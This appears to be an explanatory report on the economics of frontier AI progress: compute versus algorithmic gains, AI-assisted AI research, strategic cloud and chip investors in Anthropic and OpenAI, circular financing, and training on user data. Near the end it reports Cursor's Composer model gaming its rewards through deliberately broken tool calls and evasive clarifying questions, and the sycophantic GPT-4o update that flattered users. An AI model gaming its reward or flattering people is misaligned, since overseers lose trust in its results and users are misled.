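DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, came close to o1 within months while using less training compute. Its V3.2-Exp model, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the rough figure for GPT-4.5. MIRI's rates can turn such a difference in compute into an expected delay:

delay in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly catch-up rate)

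A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be ten months behind if compute needs fell 16-fold a year, about seven months behind if they fell 60-fold, and two years behind if they fell only threefold. DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight developers trail the frontier by months, which fits the faster rates. Part of their speed comes from following leaders, and some may come from copying a rival's outputs. If every developer had DeepSeek's budget, the field would probably have moved more slowly.

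The low cost of a final training run also understates what these companies spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that both Chinese developers and OpenAI use most of their research compute for experiments.

The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic better fits the view that spending drives progress. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025, mostly for compute, which was more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its infrastructure. GPT-5 was about eight months of progress ahead of Opus 4, which had come out three months earlier. However, both companies used some of their compute to serve customers. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, so a single score can miss an advantage in the work Anthropic mostly sells.

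*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ enough to confuse all these comparisons. The compute needed to reach a given capability varied by up to 61 times between developers, equivalent to about three years of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year. At the frontier, though, the paper attributes most progress to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods supplied about a fifth of the combined gain, compared with just over half on Ho and colleagues' figures. Some of the difference arises because the paper counts developer-specific gains separately.

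### Whether better methods need money

Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the combined gain of a modern transformer over the LSTM was more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from two changes, the transformer itself and the switch to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

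If this is right, developers got much of their measured "algorithmic progress" by making bigger training runs with a few old ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until the developer buys more compute. The evidence for an effect this strong is limited, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude.

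Finding new methods also takes compute. A University of Chicago team writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past advances, ran small tests, and found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale. A developer that can afford only small experiments can't tell which ideas will fail. This fits the assumption behind Whitfill and colleagues' result that when compute growth slows, progress slows in proportion.

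Progress from better data may depend less on chips. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than changes that need larger runs do. Data still costs money, but a developer could buy it without getting more chips.

### When labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether plentiful research labour could make up for scarce chips. They add labour to the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used:

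dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × F(X, L)^λ

F(X, L) = (w × X^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the gain from better methods, X is research compute, L is labour, and w is the weight on compute. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much discovery speeds up with extra research effort.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, perhaps because researchers who think harder can choose better experiments and run fewer of them. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra ideas go untested until there are more chips. The table shows how much research effort F grows when labour increases but compute doesn't, with w set to one half.

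| σ | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that increase implied a σ of 2.58, so the two looked like substitutes.

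But frontier models also grew, so testing an idea near full scale took more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that measure, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its training compute. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make their estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

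Whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements matters because AI could make labour abundant. Suppose AI can replace human researchers while the amount of compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress on methods can keep accelerating as long as λ/β is greater than 1. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.95, just below that threshold, but such estimates are very uncertain. If labour and compute are complements, acceleration requires each discovery to make the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

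Human labour could also become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research capacity a developer could have with unlimited compute:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labour, a is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one task replaces another. If σ is one half, an AI that can do half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, and one that can do 90% raises it at most 100-fold. Spending more on copies of the AI can't raise capacity past these limits, but a better AI can.

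### AI systems that do AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research employees, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. It also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic believes the true gain was lower than either figure.

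Anthropic's controlled tests show rapid improvement on well-defined work. When asked to speed up code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong and used Claude as the judge, the second result is better evidence that models are improving than that they match people.

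In a longer project, Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Human researchers need large experiments because they have the same difficulty with transfer.

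According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much more OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they add to its research. If Naam is right that the agents' success on OpenAI's real work has grown much more slowly than benchmarks would predict, forecasts based on benchmarks overstate how soon agents could take over research, even if agents already help with parts of it.

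Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

(λ/β) × u × v > 1,

where u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point, and v is the number of ECI points gained per unit rise in the natural logarithm of effective compute. They estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of methods by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Epoch AI's data give a v of about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

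One estimate of u, the productivity gain per point of model score, is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was released when measured productivity gains from AI were close to zero. Spreading Anthropic's fourfold gain over those 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would give about 4% a point.

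The 15% threshold is uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year while research effort still triples, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But with a v of 6.5, tenfold gains from methods alone would add 15 ECI points a year. The best score has risen by only about 14 points a year in total, so the tenfold figure, the v of 6.5, or both must be too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026 but was getting stronger.

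AI can speed up research considerably without reaching that point, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, though Anthropic's compute was growing fast at the time. Progress may also come in spurts as AI speeds up some parts of model development but not others. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures.

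Adding money to the model changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In this extended version, better AI raises a company's revenue, which pays for more training compute, data, chips for experiments and AI researchers. Each of these routes strengthens the overall loop, so the research route no longer has to exceed the threshold alone. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version, but it implies that AI research could keep accelerating at a company with fast-growing sales even if the same AI would run into diminishing returns on a fixed budget.

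## Investors that also supply chips and cloud computing

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders. They also rent it computing capacity, resell its models and build models that compete with Claude. Investors that also supply, distribute for or compete with the company they fund are called strategic investors. Anthropic's prospectus calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

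A strategic investor can offer an AI developer more than money. When chips are scarce, priority access to them is the most valuable thing it can offer. Amazon, for example, built a data-centre campus called Rainier to train and run Anthropic's models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports. Investors that design chips can also provide engineering help. A model runs efficiently on an unfamiliar chip only after specialists have rewritten much of the low-level software, and the chip's designer knows the hardware best. Some investors pay partly in cloud credits, which are prepaid computing on their own cloud. If $1 billion of computing costs $600 million to provide, an investor paying in credits gets $1 billion of shares for $600 million. Cloud companies can also sell the developer's models to the many thousands of businesses they have contracts with.

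In return for its money, an investor that supplies chips or cloud computing may want to be the developer's only cloud provider, or to have a share of its revenue or a say in its decisions. It usually wants the developer to spend heavily on its chips or cloud, so that part of the investment comes back as sales. It also gets information that a purely financial investor wouldn't have. Anthropic warned that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models.

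### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, much of it reportedly as credits for its cloud, Azure. OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. In 2020 Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and acquired an exclusive licence to GPT-3. In January 2023 it invested a reported $10 billion more, which brought its total to about $13 billion. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft a fifth of its sales, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a fifth of what it earned from OpenAI's models on Azure.

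Microsoft and OpenAI loosened this arrangement in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and the companies set Microsoft's stake at about 27%, then worth around $135 billion. Another revision in spring 2026 let OpenAI sell its models through other clouds. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that Microsoft now keeps all the Azure revenue from OpenAI's models.

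An exclusive cloud deal suits a developer as long as the supplier can meet its needs. By 2025 OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build, so exclusivity was limiting its growth. OpenAI has since increased its commitment to Amazon's cloud by $100 billion.

Microsoft has also stopped relying on a single developer. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Microsoft now benefits whichever of the two developers does better.

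### What Amazon and Google have paid Anthropic

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and completed the deal in March 2024 by paying $2.75 billion. In return, Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's data centres and Amazon-designed chips, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon инвестира още 2,75 млрд. долара в AI стартъпа Anthropic*. Anthropic also promised to use Google's chips, so neither investor got the exclusivity that Microsoft had with OpenAI. Amazon later invested another $4 billion. In April 2026 it added $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, as News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports.

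Press reports differ on whether Amazon has invested $13 billion or $18 billion in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) explains the difference using Amazon's quarterly filing. By 30 June 2026 Amazon had paid $8 billion for convertible notes and $10 billion for shares, bought in two $5 billion purchases. The second purchase came out of the $20 billion promised in April, which left $15 billion. Daily Sabah gives the older figures of $13 billion invested and $20 billion to come. Both versions total $33 billion. NDTV Profit lists the $13 billion, the $20 billion and the remaining $15 billion separately, which counts the $15 billion twice.

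Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023, putting in $300 million. In April 2026 it paid $10 billion and promised $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to The New York Times' *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. The widely quoted $40 billion covers only the 2026 agreement. According to Anthropic's October filing, Google had invested about $23 billion, with $20 billion still promised. These figures are consistent if Google had paid $10 billion of the promised $30 billion by then and had invested about $3 billion before 2026. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) dates the $10 billion payment to 2024, which conflicts with the companies' April 2026 announcement.

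| | Paid in before the flotation | Promised at that point | Minimum that Anthropic must spend with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | $15 billion | $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | $114.5 billion by July 2033 |

Amazon and Google attach conditions to the money they have promised Anthropic. Amazon releases its funds in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published contracts. If sales fell short, Anthropic could lose access to Google's money when it most needed cash.

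Amazon and Google both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon will own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the flotation. Amazon's stake would reach 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it has chosen not to waive a 12% ownership cap. The 14.7% figure is above that cap, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. Including staff options and other future shares makes the total about 1.4 times as large, which would reduce 14.7% to about 10.5%. Bloomberg's earlier estimates of about 9% for Amazon and at least 6.6% for Google also used this wider count.

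Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes more from Anthropic's dependence on Amazon's chips than from Amazon's shares in the company. Anthropic told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. Using several suppliers limits this dependence. Anthropic called Amazon its primary provider for training, but its minimum commitment to Google is larger and covers fewer years.

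The investments have been very profitable on paper. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, about 13 times what it had paid. Anthropic valued the notes in that holding at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) found that $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from the Anthropic stake, accounted for much of Amazon's second-quarter profit. Little of this gain is cash that Amazon could spend on data centres, although the gain may help Amazon raise money.

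### Nvidia and the shares sold beside the flotation

Nvidia designs most of the chips that other developers use and has invested in several of its customers' customers. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The plan never became a binding contract, and in early 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI instead.

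Nvidia was also one of the seven buyers in the $26 billion private share sale alongside Anthropic's flotation. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Buyer | Amount | Its part in Anthropic's computing supply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Cloud computing and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | GPUs |
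| Broadcom | $1 billion | Chips designed with Google, and chip leases |
| Micron | $1 billion | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Cloud computing |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing and packaging |

About $10 billion of the $26 billion was part of Google's earlier commitment, according to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. Google had therefore paid in about $33 billion after the flotation and still owed up to $10 billion. The filing doesn't describe the other six companies' $16 billion this way, so that money was probably new. All seven companies received non-voting shares with the same economic rights as the public's.

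### Selling Claude through the clouds

A business can buy Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. The cloud company collects the payment, deducts its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the share was 48%, or about $7.8 billion.

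Reuters calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. At that rate they would have kept about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic's payments to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Either the cloud companies' share went up or other partners received a lot of the money. Some customers who buy through the cloud companies would have bought directly from Anthropic, so the fees bring in fewer extra sales than the 48% figure would imply. But selling through them saves Anthropic from building a large sales force and lets customers buy Claude without approving a new supplier.

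The arrangement also gives the cloud providers some control over Anthropic's cash. They were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic warned that delays or disputes could hurt its cash flow.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, an investor gives money to a company that then uses it to buy the investor's products. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of the money on the cloud company's computing and $2 billion on salaries. Providing the computing costs the cloud company $5 billion. Its accounts show $8 billion of revenue and $3 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. It owns $10 billion of shares, but its cash has fallen by $7 billion, because it paid out $15 billion and got $8 billion back.

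If customers spend $15 billion the following year on the model trained with that computing, the developer can pay for its own computing, and the investment has only let it buy sooner. If they spend $3 billion, the developer needs another investor. Without one, its cloud spending falls from $8 billion to at most $3 billion, leaving chips idle while the cloud company's shares in the developer lose value.

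Anthropic's recent accounts mostly fit the view that supplier investment brings purchases forward. Even if Anthropic spent all the money that Amazon has paid or promised on Amazon's cloud, it would cover only 30% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend there. For Google, the figure is 38%. Customers or other investors have to supply the rest, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's revenue covered all but $693 million of its operating costs. The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing. Capacity was scarce, so Google had little reason to invent demand for its own.

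OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit the worrying version better. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion, mostly for compute, while its revenue from all customers was $13 billion. Investors had to cover the difference and all of OpenAI's other costs. Microsoft's investment was too small to have paid for this alone, so money from newer investors was supporting Microsoft's cloud sales.

The clearest case of circularity is Broadcom's acceptance of up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of chip rent. The contract forbids drawing any of that sum in cash, and the interest is added to the debt. At the normal rate of 9%, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of rent paid this way becomes a debt of about $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom can report sales without receiving money from Anthropic, and it recovers its costs only if Anthropic later repays the notes or Anthropic's shares hold their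 value.

Circular deals can also make future demand look safer than it is. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in contracts that customers had signed with the four largest cloud companies but not yet used. Reuters reported the same story in *Anthropic commits to spending US$200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* but could not verify the figures. Both developers had based their plans on revenue growing 20- to 30-fold by 2029. If either fell well short, several suppliers would lose sales at the same time. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent start-ups money to buy their products and lost heavily when the start-ups failed.

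The largest cloud companies could absorb such a loss more easily than their smaller competitors. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's average annual commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The commitment equaled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet. It equaled 39% for Broadcom and the network company Akamai, 63% for SpaceX, and about 23 times current revenue for the cloud start-up Nscale.

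Whether investors only brought demand forward or inflated it, AI progress speeds up in the short run, because the developer still gets chips and trains models. If they only brought demand forward, developers can keep buying compute as their sales grow, but if they inflated it, suppliers will cut back after the losses and progress will slow.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a year later. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received large equity stakes and rights to a share of revenue, and some also obtained rights to exclusivity, consultation or control. The developers had to spend a large part of the money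 on their investors' cloud services.

FTC staff were concerned that the deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and skilled engineers, make it expensive for developers to change providers, and give investors sensitive information that their rivals couldn't obtain. Staff didn't conclude that any deal had broken the law. Anthropic later provided evidence on two of these concerns in its prospectus, which described the cost of moving its workloads and cloud providers' ability to see its prices.

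The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether each partnership counted as a merger under UK law. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic didn't, because Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether the deals harmed competition.

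The use of non-voting shares helps explain why authorities have had little to act on. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* notes that these shares give an investor the financial benefits without control, which has tended to keep such deals out of merger reviews. Non-voting shares can also keep investors out of the usual disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's largest commercial relationships fall outside the prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties, because the prospectus defines both groups by their voting shares.

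In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its Anthropic stake, as a remedy in the case over Google's search monopoly. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of new investments instead. In late 2024 the FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

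### What the deals made it possible to train

OpenAI's first partnership with Microsoft offers the best before-and-after evidence. GPT-3, published ten months after Microsoft's 2019 investment, took roughly 100 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Lambda, a cloud company, estimated that the final training run would have cost about $4.6 million at the cheapest rental prices. OpenAI could probably have raised that money elsewhere, but it would have struggled to find thousands of linked GPUs in one place and engineers who could keep them working together for weeks.

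OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before Microsoft announced its large 2023 investment, so that money can't have paid for the training run. Microsoft's earlier support may have done so, and the prospect of more funding could have encouraged OpenAI to spend what it already had. The 2023 money could only have sped up what came afterwards, including the rapid growth of ChatGPT, which needed a lot of inference.

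Each investor's contribution to Anthropic's progress is harder to determine because the company trains Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Amazon claimed that Rainier would give Anthropic more than five times the compute it had used for earlier models. But Anthropic doesn't publish which chips it used for each model, so outsiders can't credit a model to a particular investor. The five gigawatts of computing capacity that Google promised in April 2026 won't start to arrive until 2027, so no current model can have used it.

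A rough calculation shows how much priority access might help a developer. Suppose a partnership gives a developer its chips six months earlier than it could otherwise get them, and training compute grows fourfold a year. The developer then has twice as much training compute at every date as it otherwise would. By the estimate from Whitfill and colleagues, its time horizon would be about 1.4 times as long if its methods stayed the same, and that ratio would stay constant.

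Finding a fair comparison is difficult because strategic investors choose developers that already look promising. OpenAI had GPT-2 before Microsoft invested, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast by the time Amazon and Google made their largest investments. DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the obvious comparisons, but they don't help much because Google owns DeepMind, and Meta and xAI fund much of their own computing. The developers with strategic investors might also have raised the money from ordinary investors, as Anthropic did on a very large scale in 2026.

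Backing from chip and cloud suppliers does not guarantee that a developer will stay at the frontier. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. An investor's own interests can also limit a developer less severely, as when Anthropic's cloud suppliers reportedly held back capacity from it in 2026.

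Priority access mostly moves scarce chips from one developer to another, so strategic investors speed up the whole field only when they help create capacity that nobody would otherwise have built. Google's lease guarantees come closest to this. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025. Some of these guarantees support five sites where Anthropic will use Google's chips. The Straits Times reports that the smaller companies developing those sites raised more than $15 billion in bonds to build them. Lenders might have refused some of that money, or charged much more for it, without a large company guaranteeing the rent.

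## What large numbers of users add to model development

Customers bring a developer information as well as money. Their use of a popular model leaves a record of what they ask, which answers they accept and where the model fails. A developer that trains on this record could build a better model, attract more users and collect a larger record. Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this loop data-enabled learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. One of their examples is Google Maps, whose traffic predictions improve as more drivers use it, and the better predictions attract more drivers.

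OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Claude had far fewer users, but Anthropic's models were also at the frontier. A developer doesn't need the largest audience to reach the frontier, though a large one might still help it improve faster.

### How use becomes a training signal

The simplest signal is a rating. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and sometimes they choose between two answers. Developers can use this feedback to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer and scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several rewards, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

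Users' behaviour gives developers feedback even when users don't rate anything. A code editor can record whether a programmer accepts a suggested line, rewrites it or deletes it an hour later. A chatbot can record whether the user's next message is a complaint.

A logged task can also become a practice problem. If a coding agent fails to fix a customer's bug, the developer can, with the customer's permission, save the original code, the request, and a test that only a correct fix passes. Later models can then attempt the task thousands of times without further help from the customer.

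### What Cursor gained from its users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published the clearest measurements. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and runs every time the user types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains it on users' responses. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

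0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

This method needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version don't show how users would react to the new one's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next training step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives about 33 million requests in two hours, and a product with a thousandth of that traffic would need 83 days to receive as many. A large audience therefore helps most when a developer needs fresh data quickly.

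The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Training on user responses taught the model when not to make a suggestion, which programmers value, but these figures are little evidence that it became better at writing code.

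*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor releases a new version of Composer, the model behind its coding agent, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the improvement in users' reactions. Even if all of the improvement came from learning from users, the gains are modest for a company that had billions of tokens of user interaction for each update.

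Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that real use mainly adds the person giving the instructions, who is much harder to simulate than a computer. This training made Composer competitive but did not put it ahead. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. Composer's advantage was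 its price, which on another benchmark was $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reported similar gains for its Copilot coding assistant, with new custom models raising the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%. GitHub credits developer feedback for guiding this work, but the figures don't separate the effect of user data from that of other changes to the models.

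### What Arena votes taught a model

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies received most of the data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

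To test how useful such data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
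| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not improve its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 30% added 19 percentage points to the win rate, and raising it to 70% added only 7 more. Part of the gain probably came from repeated questions, since 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the experiment used one small model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to frontier models. The MMLU result still suggests that training on user data mostly makes a model better at pleasing the people who supplied it.

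Companies can also tune models to win users' votes. Meta tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4, and the version that ranked near the top of the leaderboard was tuned for chat and differed from the one people could download.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows how training on users' approval can make a model worse. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

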